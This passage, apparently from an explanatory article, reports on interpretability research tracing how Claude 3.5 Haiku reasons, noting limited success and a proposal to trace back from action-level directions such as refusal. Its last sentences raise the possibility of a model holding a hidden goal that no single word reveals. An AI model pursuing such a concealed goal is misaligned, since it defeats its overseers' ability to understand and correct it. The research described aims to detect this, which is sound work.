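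Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, therefore remains the most detailed of these attempts to trace how a commercial model reasons. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those successes captured only a small part of the mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that researchers could get closer to Tan's question by tracing backwards from a direction that represents a whole action, such as refusing a request, instead of from a single word. This might reveal a hidden goal that doesn't appear in any one word, but they note that few researchers have tried it.
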